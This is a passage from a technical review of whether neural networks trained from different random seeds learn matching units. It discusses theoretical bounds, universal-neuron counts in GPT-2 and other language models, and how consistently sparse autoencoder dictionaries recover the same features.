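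The networks were more alike than the low scores suggest. Thobani and colleagues predicted one network's activity from another's by undoing the softplus function, applying a linear map, and applying softplus again. This worked much better than a plain linear map and almost as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns.

The result is good evidence for linear alignment between seeds, but it doesn't show that the units match. If every unit had an exact partner before the nonlinearity, the partners would also have equal activity after it, and a plain linear map would have predicted that activity perfectly. Thobani and colleagues also tested soft matching, which pairs individual units even when the two networks differ in size, and it predicted activity poorly.

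Yamins and Nayebi interpret the drop after each nonlinearity as a sign that the task uses the units. They suggest that each layer carries some directions that are irrelevant to the task and specific to the seed, and that the weights into the next layer remove them. If they are right, these networks contain both the shared core and the seed-specific remainder that the objection predicts. The poor matches could also arise because the linear alignment was close but not exact. Without a value for κ, it is hard to tell how much mismatch a small error permits. Yamins and Nayebi also cite studies of vision networks in which single units matched clearly better than chance, but that is a much weaker result than a match for most units.

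### Where units can match in a transformer

Transformers, the design behind current language models, need separate treatment because they pass information in more than one way. Each position in the input, such as a word, has a running vector called the residual stream. Each block of the network adds the outputs of two branches to this vector. The attention branch has several heads, each of which gathers information from other positions. The MLP branch passes the vector at each position through a hidden layer of ordinary nonlinear units.

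The same bound as before applies to the hidden units in the MLP branch. If the branch's inputs and outputs are linearly aligned across two networks, the fraction of hidden units that are aligned is at least the number the task requires divided by the number in the layer.

A similar bound holds for attention heads, but two heads count as the same if they attend to the same positions and produce the same output. Their internal coordinates needn't match, because a network can mix them freely and compensate in the next step. The theorem also assumes that a single head in B reproduces everything a head in A does. Without that assumption, two heads in B could together do what one head in A does.

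The residual stream has no such bound. In an idealised transformer, one can rotate the whole stream and adjust every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the function the network computes. After a typical rotation, no coordinate of the new stream matches a coordinate of the old one. One can therefore expect linear alignment at best. Yamins and Nayebi prove that this alignment can spread back from the last block to earlier ones, under conditions like those of the zippering theorem.

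Layer normalisation adds another complication. This step rescales the vector before each branch and removes any amount added equally to all its coordinates. Yamins and Nayebi construct two blocks that give identical outputs although no linear map relates their inputs, because the difference between the inputs lies in the part that normalisation removes. They show that this case also requires specially chosen weights, unless the network's design builds it in.

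These results could explain why an earlier comparison of vision transformers found strong linear alignment but little agreement between individual coordinates. The comparison used the residual stream, where the theory doesn't predict unit alignment. The theory predicts that hidden units in the MLP branches will match, to the extent that the task requires them.

The proofs cover ReLU and softplus units. Yamins and Nayebi expect the m/d bound to carry over directly to GELU, a smooth unit common in transformers, but they say the layer-by-layer theorem would need a new argument.

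### Do trained layers have many unneeded units?

Whether a hard task forces units to match in practice depends on how large m/d is. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* gives a reason to doubt that harder tasks make it larger, because developers usually build larger models for harder tasks. If model size grows in proportion to task complexity, Theiss and colleagues argue, the room for different implementations needn't shrink. For example, a task that needs 3,000 units in a layer of 4,000 leaves 1,000 to spare, and one that needs 30,000 in a layer of 40,000 leaves 10,000.

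They criticize the informal contravariance principle that Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024, not the later theorems. The mathematics of the two papers is compatible. Yamins and Nayebi accept that unneeded features can dominate a similarity matrix even when all the needed units match, and they restate the split into essential and auxiliary parts in their appendix. The disagreement is about whether the layers of real networks contain many unneeded units.

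Yamins and Nayebi begin by distinguishing parameters from units. A network can have far more weights than its training data could determine and still need most of the units in each layer. For example, ViT-B, a widely used vision transformer, has 3,072 hidden units in each MLP branch, which isn't obviously excessive for representing photographs in general. Language models must predict text on every subject, which may require a great many units. They therefore suggest that m/d is "often not tiny" and may be moderate or high.

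They also point out that language models' error keeps falling as model size, data and computing power increase together. If the extra capacity only added irrelevant units, the error should stop falling.

That is a good argument against the idea that all additional capacity is idle, but it doesn't determine the ratio m/d. Suppose that doubling a layer from 4,000 to 8,000 units lowers the error, and that the lower error requires 4,500 units instead of 3,000. The extra width was useful, but m/d fell from 75% to about 56%. Larger models also usually have more layers as well as wider ones, so a gain from scaling doesn't show which layers needed the extra units.

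### What would settle the ratio

Yamins and Nayebi present their estimate as a starting assumption and name three kinds of experiment that could test it.

Pruning means removing units from a trained layer and measuring how the error rises. If a layer of 4,000 units still reaches the required error after losing 3,000, then m is at most 1,000 and the bound guarantees no more than 25%. A differently trained network might need even fewer units, so pruning gives only an upper limit on m.

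Width-restricted retraining trains the network again from scratch with a narrower layer. Success with 1,000 units would again show that m is at most 1,000. Failure would suggest that m is larger but wouldn't prove it, because training can miss a solution that exists. Many failed runs with different seeds and training settings would be stronger evidence.

A bottleneck is harder to interpret because it limits the number of directions in a layer's activity, while m counts units that bend in different places. All 4,000 units could be in use even if the next layer needed only 500 weighted mixtures of their activity.

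All three methods are therefore better for refuting a high value of m/d than for establishing one. Some older evidence suggests that m/d is low in at least one setting. Casper and colleagues found that the extra units in widened versions of AlexNet were largely prunable or redundant. Neither prunable nor redundant units add to m, so m/d probably fell as the layers in those networks grew.

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, provide related but less direct evidence from language models. They trained small LLaMA-style models from scratch on web text, at nominal sizes of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. For each size, they varied the width of the MLP hidden layers from one to eight times the width of the residual stream and measured how the variance of the hidden activity was spread across directions.

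They used two measures of the number of directions in use. The hard rank mostly counts directions with a large share of the variance, and the soft rank gives more weight to directions with a small share. If one direction had half the variance and fifty others had 1% each, the hard rank would be about 4 and the soft rank about 14.

| Model | Growth of soft rank when width doubles | Growth of hard rank when width doubles |
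|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 130 million | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 250 million | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

These figures come from fitted power laws. The fits for the hard rank are poor in the smallest and largest models, so its growth rate is uncertain. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening a layer mostly adds directions with little variance, while the dominant ones take up a shrinking share of the width.

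The layer may need more than its dominant directions. Variance is a poor guide to need, because scaling a ReLU unit, with its outgoing weights adjusted to compensate, changes its variance but not the output. Jha and Reagen themselves cite work in which small components of trained transformers carry critical information. Their measures also count directions, whereas m counts units. The results are compatible with most of the added units being useful in rare cases, or with most of them doing nothing.

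### Whether a bias toward simplicity makes layers minimal

If training favours simple solutions, as Huh and colleagues argue, it might produce the minimality that the zippering theorem needs. Weight decay only partly does this, because it discourages units that later layers don't use but leaves duplicate units in place. A layer of 8,000 units could hold 3,000 distinct features and 5,000 copies of them. Even if every feature were shared between seeds, giving the layer a complete shared core, the layer wouldn't be minimal.

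Some theory suggests a stronger pressure. According to *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026), a penalty on the weights allows a wide layer no more total weight than a narrow one, so training pushes weight matrices toward low effective rank whatever their width. In deep linear networks, this eventually reduces every matrix to rank one, so all its units compute multiples of the same weighted sum.

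A layer with a low-rank weight matrix can still use many units, however. In a linear network, a rank-one matrix produces a layer of scaled copies, although one unit would be enough. In a ReLU network, units can apply different thresholds to the same weighted sum. Their weight matrix then has rank one, but each unit bends at a different point and counts towards m if the task requires that bend. A bias towards low rank could therefore make a network's function simpler without putting its spare units to use or switching them off.

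In the language models, the soft rank kept growing nearly in proportion to the layer's width, up to a width eight times that of the residual stream. This also counts against the idea that training leaves spare units silent, because the soft rank should then have levelled off once the layer had enough units. Either the extra units were still useful to the models, or training had filled some of them with activity that the task didn't need.

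Even a strong bias towards simplicity wouldn't necessarily lead different runs to learn the same features. If orange colouring and round ears helped the tiger network equally and required equally simple weights, the seed could still determine which one it learned.

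## Counts of neurons that recur across model seeds

To see how much depends on the seed, researchers train one network design on the same data with several different seeds and look for each neuron's counterpart in the other runs. They usually feed two of the networks the same inputs and compute the correlation between the activity of a neuron in one and that of a neuron in the other. A correlation of 1 means one activity is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

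### Early counts in image classifiers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks based on AlexNet from different random starting weights. Each labelled about 59% of held-out photographs correctly. The researchers correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another, and counted the units that had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5.

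| Layer | Units | Share without a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Across the five layers, about 35% of the 1,376 units had a counterpart. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core set of features and that each also learns some rarer features the others lack.

The result depends on the pairing rule. In semi-matching, each unit is paired with its most correlated partner, and several units may share the same one. In one-to-one matching, each partner can be used only once. The two rules agreed for most units, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suspect this is because networks use different numbers of units to represent the same content. If one network has six units for faces and another has five, one-to-one matching has to pair the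 sixth with an unrelated unit and counts it as a mismatch, while semi-matching lets it share a face unit and counts it as a match.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) points out that semi-matching also depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose one layer has only a fur unit, and another has a fur unit and an unrelated stripes unit. The average score is 1 from the first layer to the second but 0.5 in the other direction, because the stripes unit has no good match.

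### The reference count in GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) provided the standard count for language models at the time. The researchers used public replications of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in small and medium sizes, with five versions of each size that differed in their seed. They ran the models on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded the activations of the neurons, which are the hidden units of the MLP branches. For each neuron in one version, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four.

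The best of many thousands of candidates will always look fairly good, so they also needed a baseline. They multiplied the activity of each layer by a random matrix, which is roughly a random rotation. The new coordinates contain nearly the same information, but each one mixes all the neurons in the layer. They then found each neuron's highest correlation with these mixtures and subtracted it:

excess correlation = average over the four other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture)

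Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. For example, a neuron with an average best correlation of 0.85 and a baseline of 0.25 has an excess of 0.6 and counts as universal. One with a best correlation of 0.7 and a baseline of 0.3 does not, although it would have passed the test that Li and colleagues used. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses another safeguard, choosing the partners on one set of inputs and measuring their correlation on another.

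In the medium GPT-2 model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 model and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which is from a different family. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. But Pythia-160M has as many MLP neurons as the small GPT-2 and less than a third of its universal share, so size can't be the whole explanation. The two families also differ in their training text and in how they encode a token's position. The GPT-2 models were trained with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, and Pythia-160M was not.

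A universal neuron in the medium model usually had a counterpart in all four models trained from other seeds. For these neurons, the gap between the best-matching and worst-matching model averaged only 0.105. This suggests that one small set of neurons recurs in all five runs, rather than each pair of runs sharing a different set. The counterparts also tended to lie at similar depths.

### What the recurring neurons respond to

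Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them. The most common families were:

- Unigram neurons, which respond to one particular word or piece of a word and lie mostly in the first two layers. Some respond to a single letter, and 18 of the 26 English letters had such a neuron.
- Previous-token neurons, which respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma.
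- Position neurons, which respond to how far into the text a token is.
- Syntax neurons, which respond to features such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Semantic neurons, which respond to a topic or context, such as medical writing or places in Canada.

In the later layers, almost all universal neurons have a clear effect on the predicted next token. Some raise the probability of a group of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it.

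Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond very strongly, as expected of a neuron that tracks a single feature. The activity of other neurons mostly follows a bell curve, as it would if each neuron mixed many features. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights despite weight decay, so Gurnee and colleagues infer that they are important to the model.

Many universal neurons looked like duplicates. For example, 105 of them responded to the marker at the start of a text. The number of distinct universal features is therefore smaller than the number of universal neurons. But few of the apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights. The neurons in a group may respond alike to common inputs and differently to rare ones, or each may make a slightly different error that averages out over the group.

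A count of matched neurons leaves out some of the regularities that recur across seeds. In all five medium models, neurons that promote a group of tokens become more common from about halfway through the network, and neurons that suppress a group of tokens outnumber them near the end.

### When the matches form

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied the same excess-correlation measure to five small GPT-2 models during training. Using 5 million tokens, they compared one reference model with each of the other four separately, instead of averaging over the four. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed at three points in training.

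| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The count of universal neurons depends far more on the choice of threshold than on the additional training. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the final count by almost five, whereas tripling the number of steps raises it by about a fifth. Most of the universal neurons present at 300,000 steps had therefore probably appeared within the first 100,000, a quarter of the full training run.

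Individual neurons were also fairly stable. More than 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The rate exceeded 90% in the last two of the twelve layers and was lowest in the early middle layers. Some of the losses may reflect only small changes, since a neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost.

Vision networks show a similar pattern. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared seeds of four standard image classifiers after each of the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). Nearly all of the eventual agreement between seeds had formed by the end of the first epoch, well before accuracy levelled off. They conclude that the agreement comes largely from the statistics of the images and the design of the network, not from the final solution to the task.

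If so, the difficulty of the task explains less of the shared core than the contravariance principle suggests. Bansal and colleagues' networks learned compatible early layers from half-random labels, which supports the same conclusion. But the timing alone isn't enough to establish it, because the first pass through ImageNet, the main dataset in the study, includes more than a million labelled photographs, and the task could already have shaped the network substantially by then.

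### An ablation without matched controls

Nandan and colleagues also tested whether universal neurons matter by setting their outputs to zero. This substantially shifted the model's predicted probabilities and raised its error, most of all for neurons in the first layer. Zeroing non-universal neurons had little effect. The researchers conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

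The controls are too weak to support that conclusion. Nandan and colleagues don't describe any attempt to match the universal and non-universal neurons by number, weight size or activity. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, and silencing a neuron with large weights should do more damage whether or not it recurs in other runs. A fair control group would have the same number of non-universal neurons, drawn from the same layers, with similar weights and activity.

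The result for the control group is also surprisingly small. Nandan and colleagues report silencing all the non-universal neurons, which make up about 94% of the total at the 0.5 threshold. Taken literally, this would mean that the small GPT-2 hardly needs most of its MLP neurons, which would require much stronger evidence.

### Counts in larger models

No seed comparison of this kind covers the largest language models, because few developers train a large model several times. Researchers have instead compared different models of similar size.

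*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) introduced the method for vision. It compares models that differ in design, training data and task, including image classifiers and image generators. Two neurons count as a pair if each is among the other's five most correlated neurons. Across several classifiers and a generator, the method typically found around 50 shared concepts, such as edges, faces and the colour red. That is few for models with many thousands of units between them, but the test is strict because a concept has to appear in every model.

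In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version of this comparison to language models with up to 30 billion parameters, roughly 75 times as many as the medium GPT-2. They paired models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and ran each pair on about 10 million tokens. Two neurons matched only if each was the other's most correlated neuron.

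The number of matches grew with the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. The largest model had about 2 million neurons, 50 times as many as the smallest, which had about 40,000. Over that range, the formula gives between 7 and 15 times as many matches, so the matched share falls to between a seventh and a third of its starting value. The method alone produces few matches. When the researchers shuffled one model's activity so that it no longer lined up with the same text, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, and the growth with size disappeared.

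These counts aren't comparable with the percentages for GPT-2. The models compared here differ in much more than their seed, which should reduce the number of matches. But the rule sets no minimum correlation, so it can accept a weak match if neither neuron has a better one. It also excludes duplicates. If one model has two fur neurons and the other has one, only one pair can form, whereas both of the first model's neurons would count as universal under the excess-correlation test. Dravid and colleagues found that a looser rule, which accepts any of several nearest neighbours, produces more matches but hardly changes the rate of growth, so the trend is more reliable than any single count.

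### How two matches can vanish while the plane stays the same

A neuron can lack a counterpart in another network that contains the same information, as in the rotated tiger layer. A second example lets us calculate how much correlation is lost. Network A has one unit for fur and one for stripes. Network B's first unit computes fur + stripes, and its second computes stripes − fur + 10.

| Photograph | A: fur | A: stripes | B: unit 1 | B: unit 2 |
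|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Bear | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Deckchair | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Tiger | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

B's activity is A's activity rotated by 45 degrees, then scaled up and shifted. The two units span the same plane in both networks, and a linear map recovers A's values exactly. Fur is half of (unit 1 − unit 2 + 10), and stripes are half of (unit 1 + unit 2 − 10).

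Yet each of A's units has a correlation of only 0.71 or −0.71 with each of B's, so neither has a match at a threshold of 0.75. In a large layer, they could also fail the excess-correlation test. With a baseline of 0.25, the excess would be 0.46.

Mixing more units lowers the correlations further. If each unit in B combined n independent features of A at equal strength, the best correlation would be 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four features and 0.1 for a hundred.

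Two networks can also group the same features into neurons differently. Suppose a neuron in one network responds to fur and street signs, and the closest neuron in another responds to fur and boats. If the three features are independent and equally strong, the correlation between the two neurons is 0.5. Both networks may represent all three features, but this pair of neurons wouldn't count as a match.

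### How often this happens in trained networks

Li and colleagues tested for rotations within small groups of units by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in another, with a penalty for using many of them. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units predicted each target with an error of 0.24, compared with 0.17 when all 96 could contribute and about 0.5 under the heaviest penalty, when almost none could. Many first-layer units without a one-to-one counterpart may therefore correspond to a small group of units in the other network. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even when every unit could contribute, for reasons the researchers didn't understand.

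A later search for small groups was even less successful. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) looked for sets of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other's activity within a chosen tolerance. It found very few small sets near either the input or the output, although whole layers near the output were still similar. This suggests that small rotations like the one above don't explain most missing matches, because they should have made small sets common.

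Kapoor and colleagues compared whole layers using three increasingly strict scores. The first allows any linear map between the two networks, the second only a rotation or reflection, and the third only a reordering of the units. The second score was nearly as high as the first in every layer, so stretching accounts for little of the difference between seeds. The third score was lower, but still well above that of untrained networks.

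They then rotated one network's units at random and recalculated the reordering score. The figures are average correlations for the lowest- and highest-scoring layers.

| Network | Original units | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

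Rotation almost always reduced the score, and in one ResNet18 layer the original score was about three times the rotated one. The networks therefore share some of their individual axes as well as the space they span. However, random mixtures of units can apparently reach an average correlation of 0.74 in one layer of ResNet50, perhaps because many of its units rise and fall together. A raw correlation above 0.5 would then be weak evidence that individual neurons match, which is why Gurnee and colleagues subtract a baseline.

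Agreement also depends on the test images. When Kapoor and colleagues used 17 sets of unusual images, such as distorted photographs, the early layers stayed closely aligned, but the deeper layers diverged more as the images became less like the training data.

### What a low count can establish

The GPT-2 counts rule out the strongest version of convergence, in which most neurons have close counterparts in every run. They don't show that the other 95% or more are specific to one run, because a neuron can also lack a match when the representation is rotated, when shared features are grouped differently, or when the matching threshold is strict.

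We also can't infer from these counts how many neurons the task requires. Nearly all of GPT-2's neurons presumably count as used in Yamins and Nayebi's sense, since trained weights are almost never exactly zero. So if their exact theorem extends to GPT-2's GELU units, the low count of recurring neurons implies that the runs are not exactly aligned. In that case only the approximate bound is left, and its κ is unknown.

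Gurnee and colleagues take their count as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. They suggest repeating the comparison with a learned dictionary of feature directions, which could find a shared feature even when each network spreads it over different neurons.

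## Counts of dictionary features that recur when only the dictionary's seed changes

Building the kind of dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues suggest requires finding feature directions that single neurons don't reveal. Most researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activity of one layer of a larger model. The SAE learns to express each pattern of activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has a direction in the layer and a set of inputs that activate it.

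### How a sparse autoencoder works

According to the superposition hypothesis, many neurons mix unrelated features because a layer can represent more features than it has units, as long as only a few features are present at once.

Suppose a layer with two units represents three features. Fur has the direction (1, 0), stripes (0, 1) and boats (0.6, 0.8). The first unit responds to fur and boats, and the second to stripes and boats, so neither has a single meaning. A boat of strength 5 produces the activity (3, 4). A well-trained SAE with three latents would process this activity in three steps:

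1. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the activity for each latent. If the weights equal the feature directions, the results are 3 for fur, 4 for stripes and 5 for boats.
2. A sparsity rule removes most of these values. The TopK rule keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 1 only the 5 for boats remains.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by its latent's direction and adds the results, which gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

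In symbols, a TopK SAE computes

x̂ = D TopK(Ex + e) + d

where x is the layer's activity, x̂ is the reconstruction, E and D hold the encoder and decoder weights, and e and d are constants. Training adjusts all four to make the squared difference between x and x̂ as small as possible.

Older SAEs use ReLU instead of TopK and add an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values. The activity (3, 4) could also be written as 3 of fur plus 4 of stripes, but those values sum to 7, so the penalty is higher than for the boat alone, which has a value of 5.

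In the experiments below, researchers train several SAEs on the same activity from the same network and vary only the dictionary's seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. Because the dictionaries all describe one representation, any disagreement between them comes from the SAEs used to measure it, not from differences between models.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose ran the best-known test of this kind in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026, first released in January 2025). They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for every SAE.

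Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first paired them up using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. This similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

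By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. The similarities formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated pairs, so the low figure isn't mainly due to pairs that narrowly failed the rule. Dropping the one-to-one requirement and matching each latent to its nearest neighbour gave almost the same percentage.

The exact figure is less certain. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group both researchers belong to, reported 53% for a pair of SAEs with the same description and the same rule. The post also explained the 0.7 threshold, which excludes more than 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder pairings disagree.

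Paulo and Belrose then compared nine dictionaries and found that, on average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each of the other runs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some latents therefore recur far more reliably than others. The share of latents found in only one dictionary fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests that some latents would remain unmatched in any small collection of runs.

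For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. These dictionaries also had four times as many latents, so the result doesn't show that larger models are harder to describe consistently.

These figures are a baseline for comparing models. If two dictionaries for the same model share 42% of their latents, a 42% match between dictionaries for two different models is no evidence that the models differ.

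### Size, sparsity and training time

Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of features shared between seeds falls as dictionaries grow. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports a similar trend for GPT-2 small. It compares two dictionary seeds at three sizes, using web text (OpenWebText) or simple children's stories (TinyStories).

| Latents | Matched, web text | Matched, stories |
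|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 83% | 71% |
| 6,144 | 66% | 71% |
| 12,288 | 55% | 56% |

Changing the training text affected the features more than changing the seed did. When the two SAEs were trained on different text collections, between 6% and 29% of their features matched. A dictionary therefore depends partly on the text researchers choose, even when the model is the same.

Agreement also falls as k, the number of latents active at once, increases, and it rises with longer training. For the most recent count, reported in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M with three seeds. They called a feature stable if each of the other two dictionaries had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and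 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. Most latents in the k = 256 dictionaries never activated, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. Among the features the researchers could classify at k = 64, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Lim and colleagues ignored the encoder and let several latents share a partner. Their matches seem genuine. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while a feature and its second-best match were almost uncorrelated. When the researchers rotated one dictionary at random, no pair reached 0.7.

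They also found that features with close neighbours in their own dictionary recurred more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that dictionaries trained from any seed should learn an isolated direction, while in a crowded region different seeds could lead to different directions. They suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run has to represent, and that isolated features may depend on chance in the starting weights.

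In both studies, every SAE saw the data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, so agreement might be lower if the order varied too.

### Readable features that a single run misses

Researchers could discard the unmatched latents if they were noise. To test whether they were, Paulo and Belrose used a language model to write a short explanation of each latent from 40 examples of text that activated it. The model then used only the explanation to predict which of 200 new texts activated the latent. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5.

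The average score was 0.72. Latents that recurred in more dictionaries tended to score better, but many latents found in only one dictionary also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words and scored 0.56. The similarity between the two directions was only 0.10. The researchers picked this pair to show a strong contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a single run can miss a feature that people would find meaningful.

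How often a latent is active only partly explains whether it recurs. The latents with counterparts in all eight other dictionaries were mostly among the more active ones, and the rarest latents usually had none. But many unmatched latents were active more often than the ones that always recurred.

### Why the same activity produces different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of SAE training, meaning sets of weights that no small adjustment can improve. Different starting weights can lead to different optima. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK makes this worse because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in the activity can push one latent out of the top k and bring in another at full strength. But they would have expected different optima to share more features.

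The optima can differ so much partly because a dictionary has no natural level of detail. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how features split as dictionaries grow. In earlier work, a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded characters.

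Larger dictionaries can also combine features. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, and it uses two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it uses only one. The sparsity rule favours the second dictionary, although it contains no new information.

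With seven latents, the dictionary can use six for the colours and shapes and one for a combination. If blue squares and red circles are equally common, a latent for either one saves the same amount, and the seed may determine which one the dictionary learns. Larger dictionaries have more choices of this kind, which would explain why their features recur less often across seeds.

Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE often split a latent into meaningful parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so they held information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated what was already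 there.

A related problem, absorption, seems less important. It occurs when a specific latent takes over part of a general one. For example, a latent for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because another latent already responds to that word. EleutherAI's post presented absorption as a likely cause of the disagreement, since dictionaries trained with different seeds might absorb different words. The later paper argues that it isn't the main cause, because longer training increases absorption but also makes dictionaries more similar.

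Experiments with artificial data show that two dictionaries can differ even when both contain close matches to the true features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The latents that best matched the true features had an average similarity of 0.95 to them, but the average similarity between two full dictionaries was 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, there were several good candidates for the same feature, and different runs could learn different ones. With 800 true features and 80 latents, the two averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60 because there were too few latents to represent every feature.

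### The case that dictionaries can agree

Paulo and Belrose cite two earlier studies as finding higher overlap, with more than 90% of latents recurring between dictionary seeds on GPT-2. One of them, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), says that ReLU dictionaries with different seeds learn similar features but gives no percentage.

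Paulo and Belrose suggest that the higher figure arose because the earlier dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 2024 GPT-2 dictionary was comparable in size to the 32,768-latent dictionaries on Pythia-160M. It started with 46,080 latents, of which about 26,000 remained active. The activation rule is a more plausible explanation, because Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK on GPT-2, even at the same level of sparsity.

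The 2024 study also trained SAEs to preserve the model's final output rather than reconstruct the layer's activity. Their features differed greatly between seeds, but agreed again when the SAEs also had to reproduce the activity of later layers. Matching the output alone left much of the feature set undetermined, as in the objection from spare capacity.

Song and colleagues accept that dictionaries from different runs often contain different features, but they don't think this is unavoidable. They argue that researchers should report consistency alongside reconstruction error and sparsity, because many uses of SAEs depend on features recurring across runs. Someone who switches off a latent to remove a bias, for example, would want to find the same latent in the next dictionary.

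Their measure pairs the decoder directions of two dictionaries one to one and averages the similarities:

PW-MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here n is the number of latents, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions in the i-th pair of the best possible pairing. The measure's full name is pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. The researchers tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the most consistent one.

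| Type of SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK (k is an average over many inputs) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated (separates whether a latent is active from how strongly) | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU (each latent learns its own threshold) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The value of 0.82 is an average similarity, not the share of features that recur. If every pair had a similarity of 0.82, all of them would pass a threshold of 0.7. The average would be about the same if 73% of pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.33, but then only 73% would pass. Song and colleagues group the pairs from one comparison of TopK dictionaries by similarity, and about 83% were above 0.58. So at most 83% could pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold, even without the requirement that the encoder agree, and this upper limit is still far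 above 42%.

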